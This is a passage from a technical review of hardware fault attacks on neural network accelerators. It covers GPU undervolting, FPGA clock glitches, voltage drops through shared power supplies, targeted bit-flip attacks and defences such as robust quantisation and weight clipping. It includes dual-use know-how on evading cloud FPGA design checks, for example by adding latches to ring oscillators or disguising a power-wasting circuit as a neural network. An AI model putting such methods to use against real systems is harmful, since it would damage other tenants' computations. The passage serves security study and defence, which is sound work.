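Qiu and colleagues also attacked a GeForce GTX 1050 and a GeForce MX230. Accuracy fell less on the MX230, which they attribute to its narrow range of usable settings. Across all three GPUs, the average loss was 67.7 percentage points when they targeted each input and 61.3 when they targeted the whole data set. The preprint's headline figure of 64.5% is the average of these two numbers, so it is also a loss in percentage points.

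Sun, the preprint's joint first author, published the journal version in 2024. Wang and Oswald give its average accuracy loss as 69.1%. This higher figure is close to the preprint's result for faults aimed at each input, so the journal version may report only that kind of attack or may include new measurements. By either figure, aimed faults removed roughly two thirds of the networks' accuracy.

The researchers also tried to make a network give a wrong answer of their choice. They succeeded in 67.9% of attempts, but this result covers only LeNet-5 recognising MNIST digits. They made 100 attempts on the GTX 1650 for each combination of digit and wrong answer. Making the network answer 0 was hardest, with a success rate of 56.7%. According to the preprint, adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a network) succeed about 98% of the time because the attacker can adjust every part of the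 image and try repeatedly.

The attack requires more knowledge than its threat model suggests. Qiu and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the victim's weights or structure, but their search needs the model to calculate the loss, and their tuning step measures the model's accuracy under attack. A real attacker would need a copy of the model and a similar GPU to prepare the attack. *Derailed*, by Ordoñez and Yang, accordingly classifies the attack as requiring complete knowledge of the model.

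The preprint's timing resolution is another reason for caution, because it is coarse for small networks. The search adjusts the timing in steps of a millisecond, while a complete MobileNetV2 inference took less than three milliseconds on the FPGA accelerator that Ordoñez and Yang used. Landing ten separate faults on chosen values within one inference would be difficult at that resolution, so independent replication would be valuable.

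The cloud setting was also simulated. The three GPUs were consumer models in Windows computers, and software containers stood in for customers' virtual machines. The researchers built their own isolation layer, modelled on a published design, because no open-source version was available. The experiments therefore provide evidence of faults on real GPUs, but not of a successful attack on a commercial cloud.

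### Clock glitches on FPGA accelerators

On an FPGA, an attacker with access to the clock can target faults much more precisely. In 2020, *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* reported tests on a Xilinx FPGA accelerator of nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With glitches in 10% of the clock cycles used for computation, eight of the nine misclassified over 98% of images. The attacker needed no knowledge of the networks.

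The attack was far more efficient when the researchers knew the details of the model and its inputs. They could then make ResNet50 misclassify every test image with glitches in at most 1.7% of cycles. The attack corrupted only temporary results and left the stored weights unchanged, so a later check of the model would find nothing wrong.

Ordoñez and Yang needed only a few glitched cycles because they targeted the final fully connected layer, which calculates a score for each class. Errors in earlier convolutional layers often disappear in the ReLU and pooling steps that follow, which discard some of the values. An error in the final layer directly changes a class's score and can make the network predict that class.

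The researchers tested three ImageNet networks on an AMD FPGA board running AMD's Deep-learning Processing Unit. A single short glitch at the most damaging moment reduced accuracy to between 10% and 20%, measured on 300 images. By their timings, a ResNet50 inference on this hardware took more than 4 million cycles, so glitching 10% of the cycles would disturb more than 400,000.

The accelerator calculates the class scores in a fixed order, up to 16 at once, so the timing of the glitch determines which range of classes it affects. In tests with about 30,000 images, the attack moved up to 93% of inputs into the chosen range. The attacker does not need the model's architecture or weights, but must observe its outputs over many trial runs.

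The experimental setup also made the attack much easier. The glitch circuit was on the same FPGA as the accelerator, controlled the accelerator's clock and received a signal at the start of each inference. Ordoñez and Yang suggest that a real attacker could detect the start from the chip's power use. Controlling the clock would be harder, but the attacker wouldn't need to if they could cause similar timing violations through a shared power supply.

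Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, attacked argmax, the operation that compares the completed scores and returns the class with the highest one. One clock glitch during the comparison made their accelerator skip a chosen class, which caused an incorrect answer 80% to 87% of the time. The scores did not change, and the network still recognised the other classes correctly.

Malik and colleagues call this the first successful targeted attack on a convolutional network on an FPGA. Their attacker chooses which class the network will fail to recognise, while Ordoñez and Yang's chooses which classes to push the network's answer towards. The reported fall in accuracy from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7% probably applies only to the skipped class, since the other classes were unaffected. A network that fails on one chosen class could still pass a quick test of overall accuracy.

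### Supply attacks on spiking networks

Changing the supply voltage can also corrupt a network without making any signal late. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied spiking networks, which pass information as brief pulses. Each neuron adds up incoming pulses as a voltage. When this voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends its own pulse and resets.

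In simulations of analogue circuits, reducing the supply voltage by 20% made the input pulses 32% smaller and lowered the firing threshold by about 18%. An attacker could change the voltage of the whole chip through its external supply, or use a laser to disturb one part of it, which requires knowledge of the chip's layout.

The researchers then applied such changes to a software model of a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The network had two layers of 100 neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and reached 75.92% accuracy without an attack. Reducing the threshold of both layers by 20% lowered accuracy by 85.65%. This must be a relative loss, since it is larger than the original accuracy, and it leaves an accuracy of about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Changing only the inhibitory layer's threshold lowered accuracy almost as much, while changing only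 the excitatory layer's lowered it by 7.32%.

These faults acted during training. In the longer version of the study, *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, an attack lasting only a quarter of the training period reduced accuracy by 32%.

The largest losses may depend on how the researchers translated the circuit's behaviour into software. In the software model, an excitatory neuron resets to −60 millivolts and fires at −52, a gap of 8 millivolts. Changing the threshold by 20% moves it by about 10 millivolts, more than the gap itself. In one of the simulated circuits, the voltage resets to zero and the threshold is 0.5 volts, so changing the threshold by 18% moves it by only 18% of the gap.

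The longer study also tested changes to the gap itself, which seems a closer match to that circuit. Varying the gap by up to 50% in either direction reduced accuracy by at most 2.7%. The study reports a loss of 84.93% when the gap and the effect of each input pulse changed together, but the shorter version gives the same figure for an attack on the threshold value, so it is unclear which model produced the result. Neither study tested a physical chip, which would show how much accuracy the attack reduces in practice.

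The proposed defences mostly make the analogue circuits less dependent on their supply:

- **Steadier input pulses.** A redesigned current driver keeps the pulse size constant and uses 3% more power than the original driver.
- **A separate voltage reference.** A circuit that produces a constant reference voltage keeps the threshold within 0.56% of its normal value and removes nearly all the accuracy loss. It increased the area of the small test network by 65%, but a larger network could share one reference among many more neurons.
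- **Larger transistors.** Enlarging one transistor in each neuron cut the worst loss at 0.8 volts from 85.65% to 3.49%, at a cost of 25% more power.
- **Dummy neurons.** An extra neuron in each layer receives constant input, so a change in its pulse count of 10% or more indicates an attack. This adds about 1% to both area and power.

Nagarajan and colleagues note that dummy neurons detect only local voltage changes, so an attacker who lowers the whole chip's supply voltage could avoid detection. Adjusting the learning settings or the number of neurons helped much less. These changes recovered 30% to 47% of the accuracy lost in the two mildest attacks, which had lowered accuracy by only 1.9% and 2.7%.

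### Who can still change the settings

According to Wang and Oswald, Intel responded to the SGX attacks by adding a BIOS setting that disables the software interface used for overclocking. A microcode update then included the setting's state in SGX's attestation, a report that lets a remote user check a machine before trusting it with data. A cloud customer can therefore refuse to use a server on which the interface is still enabled.

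Wang and Oswald suggest that GPU makers could do something similar. They found that many research designs for protected GPU computing leave the part of the driver that controls voltage and frequency outside the protected area, so a malicious operating system could still try to cause faults. NVIDIA introduced commercial protection with its Hopper GPUs, including memory encryption and isolated execution. Memory encryption alone does not prevent timing violations, because the arithmetic units work on decrypted values.

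Qiu and colleagues recommend that GPUs accept only approved pairs of voltage and frequency. The hardware would have to enforce this rule, because a hostile hypervisor could bypass a check in the driver. They warn that this change would be expensive and that no fixed table can guarantee correct operation under all conditions. A cheaper alternative is to put the driver's power controls inside the protected area and verify the identity of anyone using them.

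On recent AMD and NVIDIA hardware, software seems to have less control than in the Lightning experiments. The restrictions described earlier, which let only the hardware or its firmware set the voltage, should prevent an attacker from freely combining a low voltage with a high frequency. Wang and Oswald describe clock control on current NVIDIA GPUs as unrestricted, but they base this on Lightning's tests of older consumer GPUs, so their description does not establish what 2025 and 2026 products allow.

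An attacker with physical access can bypass software restrictions. VoltPillager, an attack on Intel processors, sent false commands over the connection between the processor and its voltage regulator. Wang and Oswald leave open whether the same method would work on a GPU card. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment for voltage and clock glitching costs about 50 to 600 dollars. They list a smart meter, a Starlink terminal and the Nintendo Switch among the products attacked this way. They also cite a success rate of 1.4%, so an attacker may need many attempts.

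*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes tests of another kind of physical disturbance, electromagnetic pulses, on a commercial USB accelerator. At the most sensitive points on the package, 18% to 31% of single pulses caused the device to return wrong classifications without reporting an error. The errors persisted over many later inferences, which suggests that the pulse had corrupted stored data or settings. The researchers were studying reliability, but they note that an attacker with a low-cost commercial tool could produce the same effect.

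None of these experiments deliberately lowered the SRAM supply voltage of a commercial accelerator. The closest example is an attack by Givaki and colleagues, summarised by Ordoñez and Yang, that undervolted the on-chip memory of an FPGA. It achieved a "30% fault rate" but reduced the network's accuracy by only 4.92%, because the errors occurred at random. The fault rate probably does not mean that 30% of stored bits flipped, since bit error rates below 1% can badly damage an ordinary network. The same method could work on a dedicated accelerator with a separate SRAM supply, but an attacker would first need control of that supply, which the FPGA result does not show how to get.

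## Fault attacks through a shared power supply

Most of the attacks described so far need control of a voltage setting, a clock or the hardware itself. A co-tenant usually controls none of these, but can still lower a neighbour's voltage by suddenly drawing a lot of current. Circuits on one chip often share a power distribution network, the wiring and capacitors that carry current from the board's regulator to the transistors. When one circuit overloads this network, the voltage supplied to the others drops too.

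### How one circuit lowers another's voltage

Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, give the standard formula for the drop:

V_drop = I · R + L · dI/dt

Here I is the current, R is the resistance of the network, L is its inductance and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes. The resistive drop lasts as long as the current flows. The inductive drop occurs only while the current is changing, and is large when the change is fast.

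Suppose, for illustration, that the power delivery network has a resistance of 1 milliohm and an inductance of 10 picohenries, and that a circuit starts drawing an extra 20 amperes. The resistive drop is 20 millivolts. The inductive drop adds another 100 millivolts if the current rises in 2 nanoseconds, but only 1 millivolt if it rises in 200 nanoseconds. This is why an attacker switches many circuits on at once. In the earlier example, a drop of about 0.1 volts slowed signals by 17%, enough to cause timing violations on the slowest paths.

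Voltage also drops more in circuits closer to the source of the disturbance, according to measurements by Provelengios and colleagues described in the 2020 survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs*.

FPGAs suit this kind of attack because customers design their own circuits. The simplest power-wasting circuit is a ring oscillator, an inverter whose output feeds its own input, so it flips back and forth as fast as the hardware allows. One uses little power, but thousands switching together can lower the supply voltage of the whole chip. Xu and colleagues recount that researchers crashed FPGA systems this way in 2017, and that a 2018 attack used faults caused this way to recover a key from a neighbouring AES circuit.

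An attacker's circuits can also disturb the shared power supply by continually writing to the FPGA's memory blocks. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) describes such an attack on a deep-learning accelerator, in which the voltage drop can cause timing violations and significantly degrade the accelerator's performance.

### DeepStrike and the on-chip delay sensor

In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) used a shared power supply to attack a neural network accelerator. The attacker and victim have separate regions of one FPGA and share no memory blocks, clock sources or input and output connections. The attacker knows nothing about how the victim's network is implemented and cannot see its inputs or outputs.

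The attacker therefore needs another way to tell when each layer is running. The researchers used a delay sensor called a time-to-digital converter, built from ordinary FPGA logic. It sends a clock signal down a chain of 128 small elements and counts how many the signal passes in a fixed time. When the voltage falls, the signal travels more slowly and the count drops.

In a preliminary test, the sensor's count stayed near 90 in the pauses between layers. It fluctuated during each layer, and much more during convolutional layers than during a pooling layer. An attacker can observe several normal inferences, learn the pattern, and then use the sensor to start a disturbance during a chosen layer. Similar sensors can also reveal private data, which is a separate problem from faults.

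The disturbance mainly affects the FPGA's digital signal processing (DSP) slices, which are dedicated blocks for multiplication and addition. Designers often run these blocks at twice the clock rate of the surrounding logic, which leaves less time to spare when signals slow down.

Luo and colleagues tested the DSP slices separately with 10,000 random inputs and found two types of error:

- **Duplication faults.** The new result arrives too late, so the slice outputs the previous result again.
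- **Random faults.** The output is wrong but follows no obvious pattern.

If a slice should output 12 and then 30, a duplication fault makes it output 12 twice. The error is the difference between two correct results, while a random fault may produce a much larger error. With the largest attack circuit, nearly every calculation was wrong.

For the full attack, the researchers ran an 8-bit LeNet-5 on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. Without an attack, the network classified 96.17% of MNIST digits correctly. The power-wasting circuit used about 15% of the FPGA's logic slices, and each disturbance lasted 10 nanoseconds.

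The second convolutional layer was the most vulnerable. With 4,500 disturbances during that layer, accuracy fell by 14%, to about 82%. The same number of disturbances at random times during inference did less damage.

The difference between layers comes partly from how long they run. The second convolutional layer runs longer than the first, so an attacker can fit in more disturbances. Running time doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the first fully connected layer runs longest, yet the same number of disturbances there reduced accuracy much less.

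Luo and colleagues suggest that long sums in the fully connected layer absorb duplication faults, since the delayed result appears one cycle later. Convolutional layers involve more multiplications, so they may suffer more random faults. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured the two fault types only in isolated DSP slices, not inside the layers they compared.

The clock-glitch attack by Ordoñez and Yang worked best on the final fully connected layer instead, partly because ReLU removed errors from earlier layers. DeepStrike's LeNet-5 used the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps negative values, so more errors from its convolutional layers may have survived. A single clock glitch did far more damage than thousands of DeepStrike's disturbances, but DeepStrike's attacker doesn't need access to the victim's clock.

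### From programmable logic to a processor

The disturbance can also spread from the FPGA logic to a processor on the same chip. In *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* (2022), Mahmoud, Hussein and colleagues reported what they believed was the first fault attack of this kind. Their chip combined FPGA logic with a four-core Arm processor, a smaller real-time processor and a GPU, all powered from the same 0.85-volt source. They left the board unmodified, including the capacitors that smooth its supply.

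The main processor's recommended maximum clock rate is 1.5 GHz, but without an attack it ran the test programs correctly at about 1.9 GHz. When ring oscillators in the FPGA logic disturbed the supply, multiplications began to fail at 1.59 GHz, with up to six wrong bits in a result. At higher rates the processor stopped responding. The attack therefore caused faults only above the recommended limit.

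A follow-up study removed this condition. Mahmoud, Dervishi and colleagues, in *DFAulted*, used a more effective power-wasting circuit and caused errors in AES encryption at 1.5 GHz. In one series of 21 attempts, the results were:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Fault suitable for recovering the key | 3 |
| Other fault in the encryption | 7 |
| Device reset | 6 |
| No fault | 3 |
| Invalid because the attacker's own processor core failed | 2 |

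The researchers recovered the AES key from four pairs of correct and faulty outputs. They could not cause faults in multiplication within the recommended range, so the danger depends on both the voltage and the instructions the victim runs.

The voltage readings show that the FPGA logic and the processor were weakly separated electrically. In the strongest configuration that Mahmoud and colleagues list, the voltage fell by 0.223 volts to 0.627 volts in the FPGA logic and by 0.188 volts to 0.662 volts in the processor, so about 84% of the disturbance reached the processor. The chip's voltage monitor samples too slowly to catch every dip, so the actual minimums may have been lower.

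The FPGA logic and the processor shared a regulator, so the attack worked without using the processor's voltage controls. Locking those controls, which protects against attacks like Plundervolt, would not have stopped it. Separate clocks and memory protection do not prevent such attacks either.

Neither study attacked a neural network. But on a combined chip, the processor may prepare the accelerator's inputs and read its results, so a processor fault could affect the final answer even if the accelerator works correctly. The programs in *DFAulted* also ran without an operating system. On an ordinary computer, a voltage drop could crash the operating system before causing a useful fault.

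Both studies cite an experiment in which Giechaskiel and colleagues sent signals between separate chips (FPGAs, processors and GPUs) through a shared power supply unit in a data centre. A signal requires only a detectable change in voltage, so the experiment doesn't show that one chip can cause faults in another this way.

### When the power-wasting circuit is a neural network

Ring oscillators have no ordinary use on a customer's accelerator, so their presence is suspicious. Xu and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology replaced them with a neural network, which they call a power-wasting neural network.

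The network is binarised, meaning that each weight and activation is either −1 or +1 and can be stored as a single bit. An XNOR logic gate multiplies two values by outputting 1 if their bits match. A tree of adders counts the matches, and the neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the count passes a threshold.

Changing an input bit always flips the output of its XNOR gate, whatever the weight. The inputs therefore largely determine how much of the circuit switches at once. Xu and colleagues trained the weights and two inputs together to maximise how many bits flip when the network alternates between those inputs. The same circuit draws an ordinary amount of power with random inputs.

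The researchers first compared six network shapes on a PYNQ-Z2 development board, using a 256-bit adder as the victim. With the least disruptive shape, a fault flipped 3% of the bits that could be affected; with the most disruptive, it flipped 14.25%. All six networks had about 8,100 weights, so the difference came mainly from their shape. Networks whose neurons summed more inputs needed deeper adder trees and caused larger voltage drops.

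The adder was more a measuring instrument than a realistic target, because the researchers suppressed timing violations in the design tools. AES was a stronger test, and on the PYNQ-Z2 one network caused errors in 19.5% of encryptions, with 12.2% of encryptions having errors suitable for recovering the key.

The researchers placed eight copies of the network on the larger ZCU104 board and tried every combination of active copies. The table gives averages over these combinations.

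| Active networks | Encryptions with any fault | Encryptions with a fault suitable for key recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 1.1% |

More current caused more errors, but too much made the errors imprecise, and recovering an AES key this way requires a fault confined to one byte at the right stage of the encryption. A network's position mattered most when few networks were active. A single network caused faults in 9.7% of encryptions from its best position and 0.008% from its worst.

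An attacker who only wants to make a neural network less accurate might not need such precision, and could find the eight-network result more useful than the five-network one. Xu and colleagues attacked AES and the adder, so they didn't test this. DeepStrike shows that voltage drops can corrupt an accelerator's arithmetic, but it caused them with a different circuit.

### Design checks and runtime monitoring

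Before an FPGA can run a customer's circuit, software converts the design into a bitstream, the file that configures the chip. Cloud providers can inspect the design at this stage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) refuses to create an image for its current F2 service if the design fails its validation rules. Its older F1 service checked for combinational loops, such as basic ring oscillators, in which a signal returns to its starting point without passing through a storage element.

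DeepStrike avoided this check by putting latches, which are simple storage elements, in the loops. More thorough scanners search the bitstream for known malicious patterns, much as antivirus software does. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) notes that these scanners do not work against attacks that nobody has analysed yet.

Machine learning may recognise less obvious malicious circuits. *MaliGNNoma* (2024) treats a circuit as a graph of connected components and trains a neural network to classify it as benign or malicious. The paper also warns that seemingly benign circuits can produce voltage drops large enough to cause faults, and that attackers can hide malicious circuits among ordinary ones.

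A power-wasting neural network is harder to detect because its harmful behaviour depends on data that arrive after the design is checked. Xu and colleagues built theirs with FINN, AMD's open-source tool for putting neural networks on FPGAs, and it passed the design checks in AMD's standard software. Simulating the network's power use does not solve the problem either, because a simulation covers only the inputs tested, and the customer can load new inputs or weights later.

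Xu and colleagues conclude that detecting these networks in the cloud is practically infeasible, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. They report no test against *MaliGNNoma* or a malicious-pattern scanner. Their circuit was also not an entirely ordinary FINN design, because they made it fully parallel and added a controller that stores the two special inputs and alternates between them. A classifier might learn to recognise that combination, although legitimate accelerators also use parallel circuits and input buffers.

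A provider that monitors the voltage at runtime doesn't have to judge a design in advance. It could place delay sensors across the FPGA and compare their readings to find where a voltage drop started, since the drop is largest near its origin. It could then disable the suspected circuit or move the customer running it to another FPGA.

The main weakness of this defence is its speed. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a method, LoopBreaker, that takes 1.5 microseconds to disable a malicious circuit. That is probably fast enough to prevent a crash. But it is 150 times as long as one DeepStrike disturbance, so the first faults could occur before LoopBreaker takes effect. It could still help against DeepStrike, because that attack needed thousands of disturbances for its largest effect.

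Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a board-level power monitor can detect a voltage drop but cannot isolate the customer responsible, so the provider would have to reset the whole FPGA. A reset would stop the attack but interrupt every customer. Sensors inside the chip could narrow down the source, but they would collect little data during very brief attacks.

A provider could act earlier by limiting current. It might cap how much of a customer's region can switch at once, or require large circuits to start gradually, which would reduce the inductive voltage drop. These limits would slow accelerators, because a legitimate neural network also switches many arithmetic units together. None of these studies tested such limits against a power-wasting neural network.

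More recent attacks are also designed to disturb the supply for less time. *FLARE* (2025) argues that earlier attacks are easier to detect because they remain active while the victim's circuit runs. Its attack instead disturbs the FPGA while another customer's bitstream is loading, which can send the design to the wrong region. Monitoring therefore has to cover loading as well as normal operation.

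### Laboratory boards and commercial clouds

The boards in these experiments are much smaller than cloud FPGAs. DeepStrike used a PYNQ-Z1 and left tests on commercial clouds to future work. The ZCU104 in the Karlsruhe study belongs to the same broad UltraScale+ family as AWS's chips, but it is a development board with a different power supply.

A stronger power supply makes the attack harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it. One power-wasting network caused faults in 19.5% of encryptions on the PYNQ-Z2 and in 2.8% on average on the ZCU104. Using more networks raised the ZCU104's fault rate above the PYNQ-Z2's. A cloud FPGA would probably require an even larger attack circuit, but it also has more room for one.

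The experiments were also simpler than a real cloud setting because the researchers controlled both the attacker's and the victim's designs, knew where each was on the chip and could repeat the attack many times. Work on information leaks has similar limitations. The PYNQ-Z2 experiments in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) used a slowed-down victim, an amplified power signal and only two users.

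Mahmoud and colleagues cite tests of power-wasting circuits on commercial cloud platforms, and report that Alibaba Cloud still allowed combinational loops when AWS did not. Those tests show that a customer can draw dangerous amounts of power on a rented FPGA, but a co-tenant attack also needs another customer's circuit on the same chip.

AWS does not appear to offer that arrangement. Its F2 documentation describes each FPGA as divided into two parts, one for AWS's management logic and one for the developer's custom logic. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists virtual machines with one, two or eight whole FPGAs. The smallest became available in February 2025, according to AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025). For the older F1 service, AWS described the FPGAs as "dedicated to the instance".

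Xu and colleagues nevertheless present F2 as an example of a multi-tenant FPGA service. Many customers share AWS's data centres, but the published F2 sizes give each virtual machine whole FPGAs. This suggests that a customer on F2 could not place a power-wasting circuit on the same chip as another customer's neural network. Other providers may divide their FPGAs differently.

The attacks could still matter where one customer combines circuits from several suppliers. AWS sells access to accelerators developed by other companies, and a malicious component inside a larger design would share a power supply with the rest of that design. Edge devices that let separate programs use parts of one FPGA have the same weakness, and so do chips where FPGA logic and a processor share a voltage regulator.

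## Random and chosen bit errors, and training against both

A voltage drop corrupts whichever signals and memory cells are weakest at that moment, so the attacker has little control over which bits change. A neural network can keep working despite many such errors, but an attacker who could choose the bits would need to change only a few to make it fail.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and chosen bit flips in simulation on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.6 percentage points. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

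### Why random errors do less damage

The position of the flipped bit explains only part of the difference. Among 100 random flips, 12 or 13 should hit a weight's top bit, which is about as many flips as the whole attack used. Which weights change, and in which direction, also matters.

The effect of a small change in the weights on the network's loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ Σ gᵢ · Δwᵢ

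where Δwᵢ is the change in weight i and gᵢ is its gradient, meaning how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Most weights have small gradients, so changing them does little. Random changes also partly cancel, because some raise the loss and others lower it. If all flips had effects of the same size but random sign, 100 flips would typically add up to only about ten times the effect of one. Chosen flips all raise the loss, and the attacker takes the largest effects first.

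The CIFAR-10 network in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* has about 44 million weight bits and shows the same contrast. With the best of the number formats described below but no other protection, it misclassified 11.3% of images at a random bit error rate of 0.5%, or about 220,000 flips. It misclassified 91.2% with 160 chosen flips.

### How the bit-flip attack selects bits

An attacker can also use the formula above to choose which bits to flip. The gradient for a bit is the weight's gradient multiplied by the bit's place value, which is −128 steps for the top bit. A 0 bit is worth flipping if its gradient is positive, and a 1 bit if its gradient is negative.

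The stored weight in the earlier example is 13, or 00001101. If lowering this weight would raise the loss, the best flip is the top bit, which changes 13 to −115. If raising the weight would raise the loss, the best flip is the next bit, which changes 13 to 77.

The formula is unreliable for changes this large, so Rakin and colleagues also measured the actual loss. Their progressive bit search finds the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, flips it, records the new loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most, recalculates the gradients and repeats the search.

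On ImageNet, the search needed a median of 17 bit flips for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet-18 and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it usually needed fewer than 20, although one trial took 50. Storing weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 did not consistently protect the networks.

The attacker needs all the weights, a way to compute gradients, and a small batch of typical inputs (256 images for ImageNet). The attacker doesn't need the original training data or correct labels, because the search can use the undamaged network's outputs as its reference.

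Anyone can meet these requirements for a publicly released model, and a modified copy may be vulnerable too. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) tested models that process both images and text and contain a public language model. Flipping bits selected using the language model alone also reduced the combined models' accuracy by at least half in the configurations tested.

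### Can undervolting hit the chosen bits?

Lowering the SRAM voltage does not let an attacker choose bits in this way. At a bit error rate of 1%, random faults in ResNet-18's weights would flip, on average, 0.13 of the 13 chosen bits and about 935,000 others.

An attacker could adapt the search to the faults the hardware can produce. *DeepHammer* (2020) does this for DRAM by considering only flips whose position and direction the memory is known to allow. Doing the same with undervolted SRAM would require knowing where each weight is stored and having a fault map of the victim's chip at the voltage used in the attack. The attacker would also have to accept every other error that voltage causes.

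Errors in arithmetic are no easier to direct at a chosen bit. *Faults That Fortify* describes a test that repeated a tensor multiplication a billion times on a GPU at its lowest stable voltage. Nearly all the bit flips fell in the mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits, where an error usually changes the value only slightly. The Lightning attack timed its faults carefully but still could not target an individual bit.

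Some processors may produce no useful errors. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), researchers applied the Plundervolt attack to a quantised network on an Intel processor and saw no faults. They had found that multiplications failed only when the second number was at least 65,535, but values in an 8-bit network go no higher than 255.

Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, so an attacker can find vulnerable cells in advance and try to get the victim's data placed there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, and a single flip could reduce the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. That attack required error correction to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPUs with error correction off. With error correction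 on, the attack could still crash an A6000 and gain administrator rights.

The bit-flip attack is mainly a worst case for undervolting. A network that withstands chosen errors should also cope with less precise faults, but a defence against random errors may not stop an attacker who gains better control of the faults.

### Robust quantisation

Stutz and colleagues combine several defences, none of which requires new hardware. The first changes how the network stores its weights, giving each layer its own range to limit the damage from a flipped top bit, as described earlier. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that 8-bit networks misclassify as further changes are added one at a time.

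| Number format | No bit errors | Bit error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each layer, symmetric around zero | 4.4% | 24.8% |
| Range fitted to each layer's lowest and highest weights | 4.4% | 40.8% |
| Same range, stored as unsigned integers | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Same, with rounding instead of dropping the fraction | 4.3% | 11.3% |

Accuracy without bit errors hardly changes between formats, so an ordinary test would not reveal which one is the most fragile. Fitting the range to each layer made the network less robust until the researchers also switched to unsigned integers. They attribute this to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is not symmetric. That can't be the whole explanation, since flipping the top bit moves the stored number by 128 steps in both signed and unsigned integers.

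Rounding matters even more at low precision. With 4-bit weights and the weight clipping described next, the network misclassified 90.4% of images at a bit error rate of 0.5% when quantization dropped the fraction, compared with 7.7% when it rounded.

### Weight clipping

Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range during training, such as −0.1 to 0.1. When an update pushes a weight outside that range, the training program resets it to the nearest end of the range.

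The smaller range makes bit errors smaller, but this alone doesn't explain why it helps, because the errors are just as large relative to the largest weight. With the earlier range of −1 to 1, a flipped top bit changes a weight by 128/127, or about 1.008. With a range of −0.1 to 0.1, the change is about 0.1008. In both cases, the error is about 1.008 times the largest weight. Scaling down all the weights usually leaves the network's decisions unchanged and would not protect them from bit errors.

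The benefit must therefore come from how the network uses its weights. Training rewards confident answers, which require large differences between the class scores. If no weight can be large, the network has to combine many weights to produce those differences.

For example, suppose a neuron has 30 inputs, all equal to 1, and their weighted sum must be 3. Without clipping, three weights might be 1 and the other 27 might be 0. With clipping at 0.1, all 30 weights must be 0.1. The extra weights provide redundancy, so a flipped top bit in any one of them changes the sum by only about a thirtieth, compared with about a third without clipping.

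Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training the network towards 90% certainty in the correct class instead of 100%. The lower target reduces the pressure to use many weights. With clipping at 0.15 and a bit error rate of 1%, it raised the share of misclassified images from 13.1% to 29.4%, which supports the redundancy explanation.

Clipping too tightly reduces accuracy even without bit errors. With a clipping limit of 0.05, the network misclassified 5.4% of images without bit errors and 7.2% at a bit error rate of 1%. With a limit of 0.025, it misclassified 7.1% and 8.2%.

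A single limit may also constrain only the layers with the largest weights. A later version gives each layer its own limit, based on the range of that layer's weights in an ordinarily trained network. With a maximum limit of 0.2, a network trained this way misclassified 4.7% of images when there were no bit errors and 6.5% when the bit error rate was 1%. Both figures were lower than with a single limit of 0.05.

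### Training with random bit errors

The next defence exposes the network to bit errors while it learns. Its objective is

minimise over w: average of [ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct class, w is the set of weights and f is the network's output. L is the loss, and w̃ is the same set of weights after random bit flips. Including both terms keeps the network accurate when there are no errors.

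Each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights to the chosen limit and quantise them.
2. Calculate the loss and its gradient for a batch of images, using the quantised weights.
3. Flip each bit of the quantised weights with probability p, then calculate the loss and gradient again for the same images.
4. Add the two gradients and use them to update the original full-precision weights, which contain no flipped bits.

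Each training step uses a new random set of flips, so the network cannot adapt to particular faulty positions. On CIFAR-10, the flips began only after the ordinary loss had fallen below 1.75, because errors from the start could prevent the network from learning.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images misclassified by 8-bit networks, all using robust quantisation. Training with random errors used a bit error rate of 1%.

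| Training | No errors | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Clipping at 0.1 and random errors | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Per-layer clipping, maximum 0.25 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Per-layer clipping and random errors | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

Clipping provides most of the protection. Random error training adds less, though its benefit grows with the error rate.

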